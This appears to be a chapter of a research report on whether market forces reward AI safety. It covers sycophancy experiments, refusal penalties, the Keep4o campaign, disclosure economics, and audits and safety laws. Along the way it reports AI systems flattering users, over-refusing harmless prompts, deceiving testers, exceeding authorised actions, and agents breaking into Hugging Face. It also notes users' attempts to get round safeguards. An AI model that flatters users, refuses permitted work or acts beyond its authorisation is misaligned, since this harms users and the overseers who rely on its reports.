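The table shows how much a flattering reply changed people's answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

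| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying stated author (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
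| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

One flattering conversation made people surer that they had been right, less willing to apologise and more trusting of the adviser. Among participants who wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Flattery therefore also harms the other person, such as a friend or relative, who is less likely to get an apology.

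People trusted the reply less when they knew an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but it changed their minds just as much. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and people who mistake flattery for impartiality can't be expected to switch away from it.

The effects were smaller in the live chats than in the imagined conflicts. The rise in willingness to return is based on what participants said after one session, and nobody paid for anything or came back the next week. The complaints of April 2025 suggest that some people would tire of constant praise. The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval, so we can't tell from these results how users would rate an adviser who sympathised with them and also explained the other person's side.

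Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the quality that causes the harm also makes people return. This seems right for individual advice. In the economic models discussed earlier, buyers failed to reward safety because they couldn't see it or because it protected strangers. Here the harm falls largely on the user herself, but she still prefers the worse product because she mistakes its flaw for a strength.

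### How people rate refusals

The largest body of evidence on refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The models are unnamed, so the votes do not depend on a company's reputation. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. The program separated refusals on ethical grounds, such as declining to write something offensive, from technical ones, such as having no access to live data.

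Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, which is below half because voters can also declare a tie. Technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%.

Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal feels like a judgement on the user, while a technical one looks like a plain limitation. The quality of the other model's answer may also matter. If one model can't look up today's share prices, the other probably can't either, so its answer may be poor. But when one model declines to write a rude joke, the other has usually written one.

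Voters penalised refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. But voters judge only whether an answer served them, so a refusal that protects a stranger from fraud can get the same vote as a refusal to write a harmless story.

Votes also don't show whether refusals drive users away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using logs from two research collections of chatbot conversations. People who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the reply, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. Because language models are partly random, the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, and Kireyev used this variation to study the effect of refusals. For example, two conversations with a model called Vicuna-13b opened with an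 identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The user left after the model refused in one, but carried on after it wrote the speech in the other.

Kireyev made many such comparisons, adjusted statistically for the content of the prompts, and obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For the model Koala-13b, the adjustment shrank the estimated reduction from 21 points to 3, which was not statistically significant.

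The penalty for refusing varies with both the model and who is asking. It was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Users who stay after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

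Kireyev measured only whether people sent one more message, which is a much smaller decision than cancelling a subscription. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and the models are no longer current. Still, people made these choices in real conversations, and on average the choices show the same preference as the votes.

### Refusals that are mistakes

Users who dislike a refusal do not always prefer less safe AI, because some refusals protect nobody. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) summarises research by Röttger and colleagues showing that models refuse harmless prompts because of their surface wording. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that the rate of false refusals on routine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is polite, varied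 with the kind of person described in the prompt. If a model refuses more often for some social groups than for others, fixing that unequal treatment would improve the model without making it more dangerous.

Pasch found that voters punish refusals less on plainly sensitive prompts, which suggests that part of the penalty comes from refusals that seemed unnecessary. Nobody appears to have measured how large that part is. Some of the demand for less safe behaviour comes from people who want what the safeguards block. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 group, 17% of messages after a refusal used tactics to get round safeguards, compared with 5% after an ordinary answer.

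Even a justified refusal can annoy people more than necessary. In a controlled study of refusal styles, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial compliance, where the model gives some of the requested help. The style also affected whether they thought the reply was ethically appropriate, while the intention behind the request hardly mattered. This could help developers keep their safeguards, but it also suggests that users are poor judges of whether a refusal was right.

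Current models make little use of this. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave when they declined a request. The models gave an ethical reason in 70% of cases, no reason in 23%, company policy in 6% and their own limits in 1%. Hedges and apologies were rare. The most common kind of refusal is therefore the one Pasch's voters liked least. An assistant could decline the same requests more politely with little effect on anyone's safety.

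### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In the Keep4o movement, users organised to demand GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the dispute. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model that month. The company later said that some people needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

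Many users disliked a condition attached to the restored model. In late September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February despite a larger protest than in August.

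OpenAI had safety reasons to prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o. It had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with the older model, and families had sued the company over deaths and self-harm. In November, a member of its technical staff posted that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned, meaning that it did not reliably behave as it should, and that he or she hoped it would die soon. The post worsened relations with the people who loved the model and was later deleted.

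Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. She set the categories and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sort the posts into them. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, with up to two reasons counted per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
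|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Its style of conversation and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25% |
| Help with work or daily life, and a shared history | 11% |

Some of these reasons have nothing to do with flattery. A writer who has spent a year learning to work with one model loses part of that effort when the company replaces it, even if the new model scores higher on every test. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier study by Lai of about 1,500 Keep4o posts, which found both practical dependence on GPT-4o and personal attachment to it. Such attachment may also benefit people. Wu cites interviews with 18 users of Replika, a companion app, whose relationships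 with the chatbot improved their well-being.

The users' demands make the campaign look less like opposition to safety. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that demanded something specific, users wanted OpenAI to disclose its changes, explain them and answer for them, while in 42% they wanted access restored or maintained. Users wanted more control over which model they used in about 20% of these posts, and in 13% they objected to the portrayal of GPT-4o's users as addicted or deluded. They asked for compensation or similar remedies in only 1%.

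The argument for disclosure is strong. If a company can change models mid-conversation, users may not know which product they are using, and they can't judge the quality of a product they can't identify. Disclosing the model would help people choose safer models as much as it would help them keep GPT-4o.

In about a fifth of the posts with demands, users wanted OpenAI to stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, such as safety restrictions and switching users to another model. These demands conflict with safety most directly. The switching was meant to protect people in distress, who may also value the old model most. Yet an adult who finds comfort in a chatbot can reasonably object when a company decides without asking her that she is at risk. The posts can't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who wrote them. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt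 that it was, since people trusted the flattering adviser more while it was making their judgement worse.

Wu's figures need some caution. People who post under a campaign's hashtag are its most committed supporters, and each account wrote about ten posts on average. The accounts number fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. A human coder has so far checked the models' coding of reasons in a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but has not checked their coding of demands.

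A very small group of vocal users thus won about six more months of access to the model they preferred, although OpenAI added a safeguard for the conversations that worried it most. Only about 2% of the posts were mainly about moving to another assistant. In Hirschman's terms, these users had the loyalty that makes people speak up instead of leaving. OpenAI retired GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon deal, so a few of the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend may have been angry about losing the model.

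### How strong is the pressure against safety?

The commercial pressure to refuse less seems modest overall. Kireyev found that among general users of GPT-4o, each refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points. If a model refuses in 2% of its conversations, the loss across all conversations is about 0.15 points, or one conversation in 650 that ends early. A developer would barely notice this next to the effect of a faster or smarter model. The loss is much larger for products whose users often run into refusals, such as role-play apps.

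Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, reached a similar result when they used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people weigh the quality of answers against the chance of a refusal. Private companies' models refused more often than open models, which anyone can download, but still had larger market shares because their answers were better. Lower-quality open models gained market share mainly on risky prompts. A strict model can still succeed if its answers are good, but the people it refuses can easily find a laxer one, as some Grok users did when they chose it for its content policy. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that forcing all models to follow the same rules could increase the private companies' market share, which is a drawback of using common rules to stop people from switching to laxer models.

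Developers are probably more tempted to make their models sycophantic than to make them refuse less. Refusals come up in a small share of conversations, while a model can flatter anyone who asks for advice or shows it a piece of work. Flattery also costs the developer nothing and improves the numbers that companies watch, such as ratings and return visits. A developer that makes its model more candid may see those numbers fall before its data show any benefit, if they ever do.

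### Where users and safety agree

Users and safety advocates both want accuracy, at least when users can notice errors. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, more people complained about invented facts than about censorship or needless refusals. A company that reduces invented facts makes its product safer and more popular with these users.

Reddit discussions suggest that how well a product works can matter a lot to an AI company's reputation. Rahimzadeh and colleagues classified the tone of posts about AI models from late 2022 to the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of negative posts rose from 27% to 46%. Opinion turned sharply against the company when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, then recovered around the release of GPT-5.1. Anthropic was the only company whose reputation clearly improved, with positive posts rising from about 20% to 35% between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers connect this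 improvement to Claude Code, a tool for programmers, who can check much of its work themselves. Users were praising a tool that did its job well, so their praise is little evidence about safeguards against misuse.

The agreement weakens when an assistant doesn't know the answer. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with invented ones, and least satisfied with refusals. A developer that trains on such ratings would teach its model to guess. Where refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, and seeing refusals did not make people like the other answers less. But even with explanations, average satisfaction stayed slightly below that of people who never saw a refusal.

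Users soon find out that some of an AI's guesses were wrong. But a user may give a thumbs-up to a guess that two medicines are safe to take together, because she feels reassured and nothing happens to her that day.

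## Could labels, audits and ratings let users reward safety?

A label can let buyers check a quality before they buy that they would otherwise never learn about, as the hygiene grade cards did for restaurant kitchens. For this to work, someone has to assess the quality and publish the result, and buyers have to believe it. In theory sellers will assess and disclose quality voluntarily, but in practice they often don't.

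### Why silence should expose bad sellers

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can't see how many apples are inside, but they know that the seller knows. He may be vague but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Vagueness gains him nothing, so he states the true number.

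The seller in Grossman's model has no competitors and never meets the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation gives him a reason to be honest. He still discloses what he knows because buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out. Milgrom published much the same result that year in *Good News and Bad News*. Economists call it unraveling because sellers with the best products disclose first, then those with the next best, and so on down.

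Suppose that five AI assistants are worth $14, $12, $10, $8 and $6 a month to a user who knows how safe they are. If no developer publishes safety results, she pays the average, $10. The developer of the best assistant gains $4 by publishing its results. The other four are now worth $9 on average, so the developer of the next best gains $3 by publishing too. This continues until only the developer of the worst assistant has published nothing, and users can infer that its assistant is the worst.

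If developers with good safety results published them, and users treated any developer that published nothing as the least safe, a government would only have to ban false claims.

### Why bad sellers can stay silent anyway

In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind the result. Several of them fit AI safety badly.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. Suppose instead that testing and publishing cost $1.50 a month per subscriber. In the example, the three best developers still publish. The fourth does not, because publishing would raise its price by only $1, from $7 (the average for the two remaining assistants) to $8. The fifth doesn't publish either, so users can't tell the two worst assistants apart.

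Grossman's argument also depends on claims that anyone can easily check after the sale. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because it is not clear what "best" means. "The safest assistant" is unclear in the same way. A developer could make a more precise claim, such as how often its model complied with a published set of 500 dangerous requests, but an outsider would need the same model, the same settings and some expertise to repeat the test.

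Voluntary disclosure also depends on buyers noticing when a developer publishes nothing and thinking worse of its product. Dranove and Jin suggest that hospital patients may stubbornly believe their own doctors are above average even when the doctors publish nothing. If users in the example kept valuing every assistant whose developer published nothing at $10, only the two best developers would gain by publishing, and the two worst would earn more than their products were worth. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests, and published one the following month. AI researchers complained, but there is no sign that ordinary users took the missing card as a warning.

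Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. If some sellers have never counted their apples, a seller who has counted and found few can stay silent and pass for one of them. A law that forces companies to publish what they know can make this problem worse by discouraging them from finding out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. An AI developer under such a law could decide not to test how well its model can plan a cyberattack.

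AI safety has many parts, so a developer can publish only the favourable results. Suppose two equally safe models take ten safety tests, and luck decides which does better on each. Each model will lead on about five. Both developers can then publish accurate tables showing only the tests their own model won. A very alert user would assume the missing results were bad, but only if she knew which tests existed.

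Sometimes every company in an industry prefers not to discuss safety. No cigarette company wanted to advertise that its brand was less deadly than the others, since that would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes were deadly. AI developers have been more open, and several publish alarming findings about their own models, but doing so risks making customers distrust AI in general.

Compulsory disclosure solves some of these problems but creates others. Dranove and Jin report evidence that hospital report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have lowered the hospitals' scores. A developer graded on how often its model refuses dangerous requests could similarly raise its grade by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

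### An experiment with labelled AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose between good and bad AI systems when given different amounts of information. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, made thirty decisions: ten on whether a photo showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could choose alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and a wrong one earned nothing.

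Good systems were right 90% of the time, compared with 15% for lemons. One sentence in the paper gives 15% as the lemons' error rate, but the payoffs fit only 15% accuracy. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the version of the market. Participants knew that this number stayed the same throughout, but the researchers did not tell them what it was.

One group saw only the systems' names. A second group had partial disclosure, an accuracy score for each system. Good systems always scored about 90%, but so did a third of the lemons, which did well on tests because of flaws in the underlying data. The other lemons scored about 65%. Users could therefore be sure that a system with a low score was a lemon, but not that one with a high score was good. Benchmark results work in roughly the same way. Each combination of market and information had 50 people.

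The table compares the odds participants faced with what they did. The first two columns of percentages come from the study's design, and the share of decisions handed over is for both groups combined. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Decisions handed to an AI | Extra correct answers in ten with the scores |
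|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores helped people pick better systems, cutting the odds of choosing a lemon by about 91% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. With six lemons, the scores also made handing the decision to a system a better choice than deciding alone, when it had been a worse one without them. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons.

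The scores did not change how often people used an AI. Participants handed over too few decisions to AI when lemons were rare and too many when lemons were common. Erlei and colleagues asked them several times how many of the ten systems were lemons. Participants guessed too high in the market with three lemons and too low in the other two markets. Their guesses did not improve much, even though they learned after every round whether the decision had been right. Practice also taught people less than one might expect in the dot-counting experiment.

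A last group of 30 people, in the market with nine lemons, had full disclosure. They saw both the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind it, which together identified the one good system with certainty. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although that system was right 90% of the time and hardly anyone could match it alone. This cost them an average of 147 coins (about 49 pence) out of the 810 they could have expected.

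Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. They did not measure any of these motives. Only pennies were at stake, so some participants may have judged the hotel reviews themselves because they enjoyed it. The group had only thirty people, so the true share could be several percentage points higher or lower.

The shortfall matters less for competition between developers than it first seems, because it concerns whether people use AI, and regular users have already decided to. When people with full disclosure did hand a decision to an AI, they almost always avoided the lemons. Clear and complete labels can therefore determine which product people choose, even if they don't persuade people to use one.

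### Why accuracy is a favourable case

A safety label would probably work less well than these scores. Participants found out after each round whether the answer was right, so they could see that high-scoring systems did better and learn to trust the scores. A user who picks an assistant for its resistance to misuse gets no similar feedback.

The researchers also removed most of the obstacles that real users face. The scores were accurate and appeared next to the choice, and all the systems cost the same. There were no brands, habits or stored conversations. Participants took a tutorial and could continue only if they answered every question about it correctly. Those who chose well kept the money themselves. The gap between 90% and 15% is probably much wider than the gaps between leading assistants.

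Erlei and colleagues accept that safety is harder to quantify than accuracy, since it depends on context, rare cases and deliberate attacks. They think users could underestimate the risks even with full disclosure. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment but make choosing a lemon cost another participant money instead of the chooser. Comparing the two versions would show how much of a label's effect remains when the label protects a stranger.

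They advise regulators to prefer a few simple, enforceable facts, shown in a standard format close to the point of decision, over long technical reports. For AI assistants, that could mean a grade next to the download button in the app store. Apple already requires privacy labels in its store, but Erlei and colleagues list them among the measures that often fail in practice, because reporting is selective or reading them takes too much effort. Placing a grade next to the download button is therefore not enough.

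### What a user can look up now

People who want to compare the safety of AI assistants have four main kinds of published information.

| Source | Who pays | What it measures | Can an ordinary user compare products with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer | The developer's own tests of its own model | Hardly, since tests and formats differ |
| AI Safety Index | Donors to the Future of Life Institute | Mostly companies' policies and conduct | Companies, yes; models, no |
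| Common Sense Media's AI ratings | Donors and partners of the organisation | Risks to children and teenagers who use the product | Yes, if it has rated both products |
| Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified company | Whether the company has a proper system for managing AI | No, since every holder has the same certificate |

No published study appears to have measured whether any of them changes which assistant people choose.

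System cards contain the most information, and some run to hundreds of pages. They can report how often a model helped with dangerous requests, deceived its testers or took unauthorised actions. But if one developer reports that attackers succeeded in 2% of attempts and another reports 5%, the second model may still be safer, because its testers may have tried stronger attacks. The American government's evaluation of DeepSeek was more useful for comparison because it used the same attack on models from several companies.

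The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For its index, a panel of outside experts grades companies in six areas, from present harms to plans for controlling systems more capable than people. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI received a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek an F. Users can read these grades at a glance, as diners can read a restaurant's hygiene card.

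However, an overall grade can hide a product's faults from someone choosing an assistant for her father, because a company could do well on planning for future systems while its chatbot gives poor advice about medicines. The institute is also known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful systems, so readers may suspect that it favours companies that share its worries. Grok's share of American users reached its highest level six months after xAI received its D. The grade may still have had an effect, but one too small to outweigh the causes of Grok's growth.

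Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, comes closest to what an ordinary buyer needs. It rates the risk of individual AI products, rather than companies, from minimal to unacceptable. In September 2025 it rated the versions of Gemini for children and teenagers as high risk. Parents have a strong reason to care about these ratings, but they have to look them up, whereas diners see a restaurant's hygiene card as they walk in. The ratings also cover user safety much more than third-party safety. The organisation has had a partnership with OpenAI since 2024, which gives it some interest in a company whose products it rates.

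ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An accredited auditor checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its procedures. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate. A business customer may ask for one before signing a contract, but a company can have orderly procedures and still sell a model that flatters its users.

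### Who should pay the grader?

When a company pays to be graded, the grader has a reason to please it. Dranove and Jin's main example is the bond market, where a bond's issuer chooses and pays the rating agency. Many people blamed generous ratings for part of the 2008 financial crisis. Garages that test exhaust fumes can also attract customers by being known for easy passes, so local authorities check them by sending in anonymous cars.

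Honest auditors can still produce misleading results if developers can shop around. Suppose a borderline model has a 50% chance of passing each audit because auditors make mistakes in both directions. A developer that hires three auditors has about an 88% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish that result and withhold the others.

Tests paid for by sellers can still be reliable. In the 1890s American fire insurers set up the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and gave makers of safe ones a way to stand out. The insurers had a strong interest in accurate tests because they paid for fire damage. No group has an equally direct interest in AI safety tests yet, though insurers that cover businesses against AI failures might become one.

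Having buyers pay for reviews, as the magazine *Consumer Reports* does, removes the conflict of interest but brings in less money, because many people copy what the readers buy without paying for the review. AI models also need retesting every few months, which makes good reviews expensive. Donors can cover the shortfall, and they fund the two sources in the table that an ordinary user can read.

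### What the new audit laws will show the public

Three state laws signed in 2026 encourage or require independent checks on AI developers. Two are from California, and neither of those will give users grades to compare.

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By January 2028 a state agency must publish the criteria for approving them. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An auditor may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

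Each approved auditor will have to report every year on its methods, funding and any changes to its application, but the law doesn't require it to publish results for particular models. The agency must also announce on its website that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system. If a developer is sued over harm, a court may consider that the developer passed an audit, though this does not settle the case. That legal advantage seems a better reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit than anything its customers would see.

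*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation. Its system for approving auditors was the first in the nation, but Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier.

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will have a public register of them by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with its AI laws. Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, but the audit report goes to the company that was audited. The final bill bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with that company during the audit, while an earlier version would have stopped them from taking one for a year afterward. The register may make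 later certificates more believable, but it will list only auditors and won't show users which assistant is safer.

Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes yearly independent audits as the main difference from the laws of California and New York. The audit requirement applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and it starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. In Grossman's terms, Illinois is providing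 the cheap check on sellers' claims that his theory assumes.

The public should see some of the results, since the bill sets publication requirements for them, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The only source for the details is Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. According to its summary, developers must publish an overview and a redacted report within 30 days, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, the document that explains how it will handle catastrophic risks.

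Audits of this kind would be hard to compare. Suppose one developer promises ten safety measures and carries out nine, while another promises three and carries out all three. The second gets a clean report and the first does not, although the first carries out three times as many measures. Users who chose by the audit would move to the less careful company, and developers would learn to promise less. A common minimum standard would fix much of this problem, and a sufficiently expert reader could also fix it by comparing the promises directly.

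People could still learn something about catastrophic risk from the Illinois audits, and they have no other way of judging it. Journalists and business customers will read the reports even if few subscribers do, and one clear failure could become a news story, with the same limits as news of a plane crash. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, at most 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. If the audits change what large developers do, embarrassment will probably matter more than the fines.

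### Can holding back a model be a signal?

Users might also judge a company by what it gives up. Economists call an act a signal if a good seller can afford it and a bad one can't. Guarantees are the classic example. Suppose a developer promises $1 million for every serious failure of its model, and the promise attracts customers worth $10 million a year. A careful developer expects two failures a year and gains $8 million. A careless one expects twenty and would lose $10 million, so it doesn't make the promise. Customers can then tell the two apart without understanding AI.

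Grossman's article also covers guarantees for goods whose quality is hard to describe but whose breakdowns are easy to see. He argues that buyers treat anything less than a full guarantee as a bad sign. His argument requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the seller's quality. With AI it also depends on the user, who may ask a careless question or not check the answer, so a full guarantee would be expensive even for a careful developer. Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims shows that a guarantee against one kind of harm is possible.

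A company can also give up a product. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Giving up a launch costs money and delays an improvement that customers might have paid for, so it looks like something a careless company would avoid.

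How much OpenAI's decision to shelve the model reveals about its concern for safety depends on what it would have lost by launching. A company that cared only about profit would also shelve a model if it expected a scandal to cost more than the launch would earn. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another such incident after a warning from its own testers could have been extremely expensive, so even a purely selfish company might have made the same decision. Shelving a model would be much stronger evidence of care if outsiders were unlikely ever to discover the fault.

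Users are more likely to make the mistake of taking the news as a sign that OpenAI is the dangerous company, much as counting disclosed break-ins would mislead them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all developers test thoroughly and shelve three models in ten, while the rest test little and shelve one in twenty. Six out of seven shelved models would then come from the careful developers. A user who responded to the news by moving to a company that had never shelved a model would probably be moving to a less careful one.

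OpenAI's decision to shelve one model does not prove that its other products are safe. Customers were not using the shelved model, and the tests that stopped it are no evidence about how GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale, handles medical questions or requests from fraudsters. If anything, trouble in one model is a mild reason to worry about closely related models. One can also consistently believe that the company made a sound decision and that it should not have produced such a model in the first place.

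There are no published figures on whether users rewarded or punished OpenAI for the decision. Developers will still watch for a reaction. If an honest announcement drives customers away, a company has a reason to shelve its next model quietly, or to run fewer of the tests that might force it to shelve one.
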